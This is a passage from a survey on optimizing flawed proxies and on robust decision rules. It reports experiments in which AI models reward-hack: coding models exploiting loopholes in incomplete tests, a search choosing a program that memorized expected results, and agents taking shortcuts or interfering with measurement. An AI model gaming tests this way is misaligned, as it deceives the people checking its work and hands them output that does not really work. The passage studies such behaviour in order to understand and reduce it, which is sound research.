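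*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives an example with taxes. A worker can earn 1 or 2. The tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort worth 0.4. Earning 1 is better, since it leaves 0.75 after tax and effort, while earning 2 leaves 0.60. But suppose the worker believes the tax rate is the same at both incomes. A worker earning 2 sees a rate of 50%, expects to keep only 0.50 by earning 1, and so continues to earn 2. A worker who starts by earning 1 sees a rate of 25%, expects 1.10 from earning 2, and switches.

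Lanzani proves that the same bias arises whenever people treat a falling average return as constant. At any resting point they do too much. One case is a firm that ignores the effect of its own output on the price, and it shows what extra strength does to a learner of this kind. Let the firm sell $w$ units at a price of $1-0.01w$ and pay a production cost of $w^2/(2s)$, so that a higher $s$ means cheaper production. It believes that the price is fixed, and learns what it is by selling. Its behaviour can settle only where $w=s(1-0.01w)$, which gives these profits:

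| Strength $s$ | Output | Price | Profit | Best attainable profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | 4.1 | 23.8 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 24.9 |

The firm's mistake hardly matters while the firm is small. Past $s=100$, every further reduction in cost lowers its profit, because the extra output pushes down the price. Profit never falls below zero, but a firm that could produce 100 times more cheaply than at $s=100$ would earn 96% less. The investor in the first example always gained or always lost from extra strength, because the true return per unit didn't depend on how much they invested, whereas the firm's return per unit falls as it produces more.

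The firm also gets no warning, because it predicts the price at its own output correctly and earns exactly the profit it expects.

Learning can also lead to a choice worse than doing nothing. In another of Lanzani's examples, an agent repeatedly bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and not betting earns 0. The agent considers only two models, in which heads has a probability of 90% or 40%. The 40% model fits the tosses better, and after 100 of them the evidence typically favours it by about ten billion to one. The agent therefore bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss forever, although the 90% model would have led it to bet correctly on heads.

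An error of 20 percentage points is not slight, and a smaller one would cause a smaller loss. If the true probability were 51% and the favoured model's were 49%, the agent would lose only 0.02 per toss. But the loss grows with the stakes. An agent free to choose the size of its bets, facing the same kind of cost as the investor, would lose in proportion to $s$.

Lanzani proposes that the agent become more cautious the worse its best model fits the data. The agent plans against robust control's penalized adversary, with caution proportional to the log-likelihood ratio per observation, which measures how much better an unrestricted model would fit. Lanzani proves that, with the right constant of proportionality, an agent following this rule earns at least close to the safe payoff in the long run, and close to the best payoff if one of its models is almost right. The proof requires a continuity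 condition and that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. Agents that adjust their caution much more or much less than this can lose one of the two guarantees.

In the coin example, the misfit is easy to see because heads comes up 60% of the time and the favoured model predicts 40%. But if the overproducing firm also judges the random variation in prices correctly, its model fits the data at its current output perfectly, so Lanzani's rule gives it no reason for caution. To discover the mistake, the firm would have to change its output on purpose and see whether the price moves.

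## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers can make an AI optimizer stronger by optimizing one model harder against a fixed proxy or by giving the same proxy to a more capable model. Optimizing one model harder has often raised true value at first and then lowered it. More capable models have shown less reward hacking in some experiments and more in others, probably because capability helps with both the intended task and exploiting the proxy.

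### Optimizing one model harder

Tracking how true value changes takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score as the true value. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimized the answers of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

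The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ be the distance from the original language model. The average gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger $\alpha$ means that optimization helps more, and a larger $\beta$ means that the benefit erodes sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and then confirmed it in a new experiment with $n$ up to 60,000.

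By these formulas, true value under best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 6 nats, or about 1,100 samples, true value returns to its starting level at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion samples. Best-of-n is therefore unlikely to do net harm in practice with proxies like these.

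Reinforcement learning can reach that point more easily. Its gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at $e$ times that distance (about 2.7 times). Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps will have lost all its gain after about 2,700.

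The same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the model learns to favour length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length no longer helps.

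The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so this design can't detect mistakes that the gold model and the proxies share. But Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this with GPT-4's judgements as the true value, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

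In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models and more data both raised the peak, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula in which the peak gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons, and it fitted their results even when noise reversed a third of the labels. Their best-of-n tests used the number of samples that worked best for each proxy, so those results show the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it.

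Size alone doesn't make a reward model robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight open reward models preferred a good answer to one that exploited common weaknesses. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of cases, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 billion and 8 billion.

Recent experiments include much steeper falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted or rejected a model's answers, and the model was trained by reinforcement learning to get its answers accepted. The acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern, each with only 320 sampled answers for training. The training clearly did net harm, but the starting point was unfavourable because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong.

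In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of software tests with three known loopholes. The model's score on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its score on the incomplete tests reached 86%.

More training does not always increase reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that when coding models trained on easy problems, doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps changed neither their rate of reward hacking nor their performance. Harder problems had produced more hacking. Extra steps add optimization pressure only while they still change the model's behaviour, and the behaviour of these models had apparently stopped changing.

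A search over finished programs can have the same effect as training. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

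More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several setups the gap widened. One search found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but rejected it in favour of a program that had memorized the expected results. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### Giving the same proxy to more capable models

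In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, a COVID response, blood sugar control and a video game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

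In one traffic simulation, agents were rewarded for a high average speed, although the goal was a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, but agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

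The type of error mattered too. Four of the rewards included everything in the true reward but weighted the parts incorrectly, and only one of these caused a decline. The other five measured a different quantity or only part of the right one, and four of those caused a decline. This fits the theory that wrong weights are usually safer than omissions, although nine cases are too few to establish it.

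Network size and training time did not always have the same effect. One of the video game rewards gave too little weight to smooth movement. With this reward, Pan and colleagues found no decline in true reward for larger networks, but longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it.

These agents learned from scratch, whereas a language model is first trained on a great deal of text about what people want. In their 2022 gold-model experiments, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy. The larger model started better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

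*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) kept a judge of 4 billion parameters fixed and varied the size of the model being judged. It reports that larger models did better when the judge gave only a verdict, but that their true performance peaked earlier when the judge reasoned before deciding. So a proxy that works for a small model may fail sooner for a large one, depending on the type of judge.

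Two other experiments from 2026 varied model size under a fixed reward, with opposite results. Beigi and colleagues trained coding models of three sizes on the same flawed tests. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on those tests but below 10% on the complete tests. Hacking reached 8% in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% in the one with 7 billion and 65% in the one with 14 billion.

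*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less reward hacking in larger models. The models answered questions about images and were supposed to refuse only risky questions. One reward strongly encouraged refusals because it scored only the form of the answer. Another also compared the answer with a reference. A much larger model judged which answers were hacks.

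| Parameters | Hacking when the reward scores only form | Hacking when it also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

For the smallest and the largest model, under both rewards, hacks were even more common among answers whose reward had risen during training, which suggests that reinforcement learning created many of them. When the reward scored only form, the judge rated 54.9% of answers worse than the same model's answers before reinforcement learning, even at 32 billion parameters.

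The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and a penalty for anything else. As model size increased from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, hacking fell from 67% to 46% under an algorithm called DAPO. Under another, RLOO, hacking stayed at 67% to 68% and the average damage to answers increased.

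Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap depended almost entirely on the hidden score. The result therefore shows that stronger models wrote better programs, but doesn't establish that they were less prone to cheating. When the researchers inspected programs by hand, they rarely found deliberate exploits. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together.

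The gap also grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among programs whose reference version had under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. A team that moves to a stronger model and gives it larger projects could end up with as much hidden failure as before.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on office-like computing tasks solvable either honestly or by a shortcut. The shortcuts included skipping required steps, using answers left nearby and interfering with the measurement. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its final behaviour mainly from examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but was then trained by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. The difference appeared in all four kinds of task.

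Success at the tasks didn't predict how often models took shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of cases and had no detected exploits, while OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 87.9% and had an exploit rate of 11.8%. Laboratories have since released stronger models, so these rates describe earlier generations.

### Which comparisons isolate a cause

| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same | Effect on hacking |
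|---|---|---|---|
| One model during training | Amount of optimization | Model and proxy | Usually rises |
| Coding models of three sizes | Model size | Reward, tasks and training budget | Rises with size |
| Image-question models of four sizes | Model size | Reward and data | Falls with size |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | All training after the basic stage | Architecture, basic training and tasks | Higher in R1-Zero |
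| Coding agents on *SpecBench* | The whole model | Tasks and tests | Smaller gap in stronger models |

Comparisons within a single training run give the best evidence about optimization pressure, because the model and the proxy stay the same. Experiments that compare model sizes can show that size matters under a given reward, but not why, since a larger model knows more, writes better code and may learn faster. Training two models for the same time doesn't guarantee equal pressure either. In the 2022 experiments, the larger language model had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps.

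The DeepSeek comparison rules out architecture and basic training as explanations. As Thaman acknowledges, it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences in how the company finished the two models. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also exploited more than related models from the same company. Those models differ in many other ways, so the pattern supports reinforcement learning as an explanation but doesn't isolate its effect.

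### Why capability can push in both directions

A model that understands a task and can do it properly can earn the reward without exploiting shortcuts. Thaman tested this by making the intended solution harder while leaving the same shortcuts available. The typical intended solution went from 12 actions to 23, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. The rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, although an increase as small as Claude's could be chance. On a fixed task, greater capability should lower the exploit rate because it makes the intended solution easier. But people tend to give more capable models harder tasks, which can cancel this benefit.

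Capability also helps a model find exploits. Beigi and colleagues asked their models whether a given program was correct, whether flawed tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Answers that covered all three points became common about 40 training steps before hacking did. The smallest model seldom gave such answers and seldom hacked. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns inside the 14-billion-parameter model, hacking fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding ability changed little.

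A model can know how to exploit flawed tests without doing so. When the researchers switched the model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the exploits. After they restored the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hacking rate under one reward is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do under another.

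The experiments also differ in how hard the reward was to exploit. Refusing to answer takes no skill, so even the smallest image-question models could exploit a reward that favoured refusals, and extra capability mostly helped models answer properly. Finding the loopholes in the coding tests took programming knowledge, which the smallest coding model may have lacked. This difference could explain why the experiments found opposite trends with model size, but they also used different models and tasks. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary both the difficulty of the exploit and the size of the model in the same experiment.

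Exploit rates also depend on how easy it is to cheat in the environment. Closing shortcuts in Thaman's tasks lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of task success. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes, hacking concentrated on the one they left open.

Finally, the rate of hacking doesn't measure how much harm each hack does. A model that hacks in 40% of tasks and does one unit of damage each time causes an average of 0.4 units of damage per task, while a model that hacks in 1% of tasks and does 100 units each time causes an average of 1. Studies also differ in what they count. *SpecBench* includes programming failures that aren't hacks in its gap, while Thaman counts a shortcut even if the final answer is correct.

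Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but didn't combine the results into one estimate because the tests were so different. They also warn that striking cases of models cheating in evaluations don't show how common cheating is. The 65% rate in the coding experiment and the 18% rate in the image experiment therefore can't be averaged into a general effect of model size.

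## Decision rules that assume the objective may be wrong

The optimizers in these experiments maximized a proxy as if its scores were correct. Designers who expect errors can instead give the optimizer several possible objectives and a rule for choosing when those objectives rank the options differently. Economists have developed such rules, mostly for people who don't know the right probabilities. The rules also work when the uncertainty is about what the designers value, and Hansen and Sargent allow for this by letting utility depend on an unknown parameter.

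An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows the attitude behind these rules. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 balls that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability of red justifies both choices, because it would have to be below one third for the first and above one third for the second. These people prefer bets with known chances, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

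### Choosing by the worst case

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maximin expected utility its foundation. The decision-maker considers a set $C$ of probability distributions, rates each option $f$ by its lowest expected utility,

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

and picks the option with the highest rating. In Ellsberg's urn, let $C$ contain every possible split of red and yellow, and let a winning bet pay 10. The ratings are 3.3 for black, 0 for red, 6.7 for "red or yellow" and 3.3 for "black or yellow", which matches what people choose.

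Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they followed this rule. Two of the axioms matter most. Under the first, someone who is indifferent between two gambles must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Under the second, mixing both gambles with the same sure prize must not change which one the person prefers.

To apply the rule to an uncertain objective, replace $C$ with a list of candidate true values $V_1,\dots,V_m$ and rate each option by $R(x)=\min_i V_i(x)$. If the real $V$ is on the list, this rating never exceeds it. Let $\hat x$ be the option with the highest rating and $x^*$ the best option. Then

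$$V(\hat x)\;\ge\;R(\hat x)\;\ge\;R(x^*)$$

so regret is at most $V(x^*)-R(x^*)$, the amount by which the harshest candidate underrates the best option. This holds however hard the optimizer searches. Other candidates on the list can wildly overrate a bad option without causing any harm, because the correct one keeps its rating down.

Maximin can still do net harm. Suppose the present state is worth 5 under one candidate objective and 1 under another, and a plan would make it worth 2 under both. Maximin prefers the plan because it raises the worst-case value from 1 to 2, but if the first candidate is right, true value falls from 5 to 2. Designers can prevent this by applying maximin to changes from the present state instead of to total value. The plan's worst change is −3 and doing nothing changes nothing, so the optimizer leaves things as they are. If the true objective is among the candidates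 and doing nothing is an option, an optimizer that follows this version never lowers true value.

### Making distorted beliefs expensive

Maximin gives full attention to the worst candidate, however implausible it is. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences start instead from one distribution $P$ that the decision-maker partly trusts. An imaginary adversary may replace it with any distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but pays $b$ times the KL divergence between them. An option with reward $r$ gets the rating

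$$\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

To find the minimum, tilt $P$ towards low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{P(r)\,e^{-r/b}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

Substituting $P(r)=Z\,Q^*(r)\,e^{r/b}$ into the KL divergence gives, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=-b\log Z+b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the rating is

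$$-b\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$$

If the reward is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2b)$. The adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/b$ and incurs a penalty of half that amount. When $b$ is large, the penalty keeps the distortion small and the rating approaches the mean. When $b$ is close to zero, the rating approaches the lowest reward possible under $P$. Risk-sensitive controllers use the same formula for costs, with a change of sign.

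It also has the same kind of guarantee. The true expected reward falls below the rating by at most $b$ for each nat of divergence from $P$, so the protection weakens gradually as $P$ gets worse, whereas maximin's guarantee can fail completely as soon as the truth is outside the set.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, showed that both rules belong to one family. Variational preferences rate an option by

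$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+c(p)\right\}$$

where $c(p)$ is the adversary's cost of using the distribution $p$. A cost of zero inside $C$ and infinity outside it gives maximin, and a cost of $b$ times KL gives the multiplier rule. Designers can choose other costs if they consider some kinds of error more plausible than others.

Smooth ambiguity aversion involves no adversary. It comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, and rates an option by

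$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\varphi\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ assigns a probability to each candidate distribution $\pi$, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ flattens as its argument rises, the decision-maker dislikes options whose value depends on which candidate is correct. The formula separates the amount of ambiguity, which depends on $\mu$, from the decision-maker's dislike of it, which depends on $\varphi$. With $\varphi(t)=-e^{-t/b}$, this formula ranks options exactly as the multiplier formula does when the adversary distorts the probabilities of the candidates.

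### When every candidate may be wrong

A climate policymaker might have five models of the climate and suspect that none is correct. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish two worries that such a person has. One is ambiguity about which model on the list to use. The other is misspecification, the possibility that the truth isn't on the list at all. With $Q$ now standing for the whole list of models, their criterion is

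$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\right\}$$

The adversary can use a distribution $p$ that isn't on the list, but the cost $c(p,q)$ rises with its distance from the nearest model that is. If the cost is $b$ times the KL divergence, the criterion applies the multiplier formula to each model and takes the lowest result:

$$\min_{q\in Q}\left\{-b\log\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{-u(f)/b}\right]\right\}$$

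For example, suppose that an answer to a user's question is worth either 1 or −1. One theory of what users want gives it a 90% chance of being worth 1, and another gives it 70%. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the answer's maximin value is 0.4. At $b=1$ the multiplier formula lowers the two values to 0.51 and −0.07, and the criterion uses the lower one, −0.07. The drop from 0.4 to −0.07 allows for the possibility that both theories are wrong. Maximin is the special case in which the decision-maker makes no such allowance.

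### Ten reward models

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the multiplier formula to training language models on human preferences. Developers can guard against a flawed reward model by training several and combining their scores. Earlier researchers had tried using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the multiplier formula approaches the average when $b$ is very large and the lowest score when $b$ is very small. Subtracting a multiple of the variance matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution, and approximates it otherwise.

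Suppose that eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. With equal trust in all ten, the formula is

$$-b\log\left(0.8\,e^{-1/b}+0.2\,e^{1/b}\right)$$

The variance of the scores is 0.64, so the shortcut gives $0.6-0.32/b$. The last column shows the probability the adversary assigns to the two critical models.

| Price $b$ | Multiplier formula | Normal shortcut | Weight on the two critical models |
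|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 65% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 | Over 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | −1 | Falls without limit | 100% |

If all ten models score a second answer at 0.4, an optimizer that uses the average will choose the first answer, but one that uses the multiplier formula will choose the second whenever $b$ is below about 1.9.

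At $b=1$ the shortcut gives the answer too high a score because it ignores the skew in the ten models' scores, most of which are slightly above the average while two are far below it. Below $b=0.2$ it gives a score lower than any of the ten, which no weighted average of them could produce.

A result from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explains how this can happen. The shortcut gives the exact answer for a different adversary, whose penalty is $b/2$ times the chi-squared divergence, but only while that adversary's probabilities stay positive. In this example, those probabilities turn negative below $b=0.4$, and the shortcut can then penalize improvement. At $b=0.1$, raising the eight favourable scores from 1 to 2 lowers the rating from −2.6 to −5.8.

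Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a handful of models. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The shortcut is reasonable if the scores cluster around one value, but the full formula is safer if a few models give an answer very low scores, as here.

They also set the adversary's price equal to the penalty $\beta$ that keeps the trained model close to its reference behaviour. They do this for simplicity, and a developer could choose the two separately, but it has an interesting effect on strong optimization. With weight $k=1/\beta$ on the proxy, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a normally distributed score by a factor proportional to

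$$e^{k\mu-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

If one answer's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another answer is certain to score 0, training multiplies the odds in favour of the uncertain answer by 1.6 at $k=1$, by 1 at $k=2$ and by 0.2 at $k=3$. Beyond a certain strength, more optimization moves the model away from answers with uncertain scores, while an ordinary optimizer would keep moving towards them.

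Uncertainty alone does not require this pessimism. An optimizer that treated its probabilities as fully reliable would use the average score. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version, $b\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$, from a standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, and it gives the example answer a score of 0.81 when $b=1$. The case for pessimism is that optimization favors overrated answers, so a high average score is more suspect when the models disagree about the answer than when they agree.

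### When all the models share an error

If all ten reward models give a worthless answer a score of 1, the average, the minimum and the multiplier formula all give 1, because the adversary can shift belief only among the scores that the models gave. Allowing for misspecification in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' sense doesn't solve this, because their axioms put an infinite penalty on any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under every model on the list.

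The models are likely to share errors if developers train them all on the same data. Suppose each of ten models overrates 1% of outputs. If their mistakes are independent, all ten overrate only about one output in $10^{20}$, and no realistic search will find one. But if a flaw in the shared data makes all ten overrate the same 1 in 1,000 outputs, best-of-1000 will often draw one of these and choose it, since even the lowest of its ten scores is high. Agreement among the models therefore becomes weaker evidence as the optimizer gets stronger.

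A normal distribution gives every score some chance, but the deduction for a confident mistake is still small. If the score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the deduction at $b=1$ is only 0.005. Hahami and colleagues therefore require the stated uncertainty to match the actual errors. Standard training makes this harder because it records only which of two answers a judge preferred, so a judge who was 51% sure gives the same label as one who was 99% sure. Hahami and colleagues suggest also recording the judge's confidence.

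### How much error to guard against

Critics can object that the list of candidates, or the value of $b$, is arbitrary. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) argues that a decision-maker should guard against errors that the available data could easily have missed. Its method, detection-error calibration, considers a statistical test that uses all the data to decide between the trusted model and the adversary's worst case. If the test would be wrong half the time, the data can't distinguish the two. If it would almost never be wrong, the data would already have exposed the worst case, and guarding against it is excessive. The decision-maker adjusts $b$ until the test's error rate is somewhere in between.

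A simple case shows what it recommends. Suppose the trusted model holds that rewards are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that there are $N$ independent past rewards to test it on. The adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/b$. The best test picks whichever mean is closer to the average of the data, and the chance that it errs is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sigma\sqrt N}{2b}\right)$$

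where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. An error rate of 16% corresponds to $b=\sigma\sqrt N/2$. The deduction $\sigma^2/(2b)$ is then $\sigma/\sqrt N$, which is the standard error of the average. With 100 past rewards, the rule subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation. Anderson and colleagues' general upper bound on the error rate, which they derive for models in continuous time, comes to 30% in this case.

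The choice of 16% is still a judgement, although an error rate is easier to discuss than a value of $b$. Strzalecki (2008) links the parameters of the multiplier rule to observable choices, so economists can also measure $b$ from the gambles people accept.

Calibration helps least on untested kinds of output, where a proxy is most dangerous. When an optimizer produces one, $N$ and the calibrated $b$ are both zero for that kind, so the rule becomes maximin over everything possible under the trusted model.

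### Plans that change after new information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that ambiguity aversion leads to behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information. In one example, someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, and the player receives 10 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the player is told so and then bets 10 on black or red.

Before the draw, a maximin player prefers planning to bet on red. That plan wins on red or yellow, so its expected value is 6.7, while planning to bet on black guarantees an expected value of only 3.3. But once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black could be anything from one third to 1. Betting on black still guarantees an expected value of 3.3, but betting on red now guarantees nothing, so the player switches to black. A player who foresees this switch would rather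 choose a bet before learning anything about the ball, which in effect means turning down free information.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, replies that the player still values information, but values commitment more. Someone who could commit to red in advance would have no reason to avoid learning the colour. Siniscalchi explains that a theory can have only two of the following in full:

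- Any attitude to ambiguity is allowed.
- People carry out the plans they made.
- Choices depend only on what can still happen.

Expected utility has the last two because it excludes ambiguity aversion.

This reply is more convincing for a machine than for a person, because designers can often make software carry out a fixed plan. If the system isn't committed to a plan, the problem is serious, because a system that avoids information might also avoid learning what its designers want and so lose the chance to correct its proxy.

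The multiplier rule avoids the inconsistency in some cases. Hansen and Sargent show that later choices match the original plan if the decision-maker distrusts only the model's predictions of random shocks and measures that distrust with a suitable KL penalty. This can fail when a parameter is unknown, such as the objective.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a version of maximin designed for AI alignment. It assumes that an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so none of its hypotheses can describe that world completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial, for example stating that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leaving the others unspecified. The agent treats the hypothesis as the set of all distributions that fit it, and plans for the worst of them. If the hypothesis is true, the worst-case guarantee holds even though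 the agent has no correct model of the remaining digits.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps plans consistent by also tracking the value the agent would have received in cases that new information has ruled out. In the urn example, the agent would still count the 10 it would have won on yellow, so it would stick to red. In Siniscalchi's terms, the theory drops the requirement that choices depend only on what can still happen. Its basic form takes the utility function as given, so it addresses wrong models of the world more directly than wrong proxies.

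### Too much pessimism

If the list of candidates includes every conceivable mistake, some candidate will make almost any action look disastrous. The central bank had this problem when it did nothing because its actions might have had the opposite of their intended effect. Hansen and Sargent warn that considering only the worst outcomes can produce extreme policies that do badly in normal conditions.

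One remedy is a milder rule, such as averaging the models' results instead of taking the lowest. With equal weights, the answer that the two theories rated at 0.51 and −0.07 would score 0.22. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace the extreme caution of their criterion to a single axiom, under which people choose a sure outcome unless every model on the list favours the gamble, and dropping that axiom allows averaging.

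Designers can also examine the belief behind a cautious choice, as Hansen and Sargent recommend. Under fairly general conditions, the choice that is best against the adversary is also best for someone who holds one particular worst-case belief. In the example of the ten reward models, this belief at $b=1$ puts 65% of the weight on the two critical models. A developer who considers this implausible can raise $b$.

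*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealized agent that learns which models of its environment fit its experience. At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 99%. It then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across these models is highest. A higher level adds more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

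When every plan looks bad, this agent can hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human operator, instead of freezing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers did not think of. The agent avoids such an event because some of its models fit all past experience but predict that this kind of event would end all future reward.

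The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the agent needs far more computing power than any real system has. The second guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor has already caused some kind of harm and the reward doesn't penalize it, pessimism gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

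## Limits on departing from trusted behaviour

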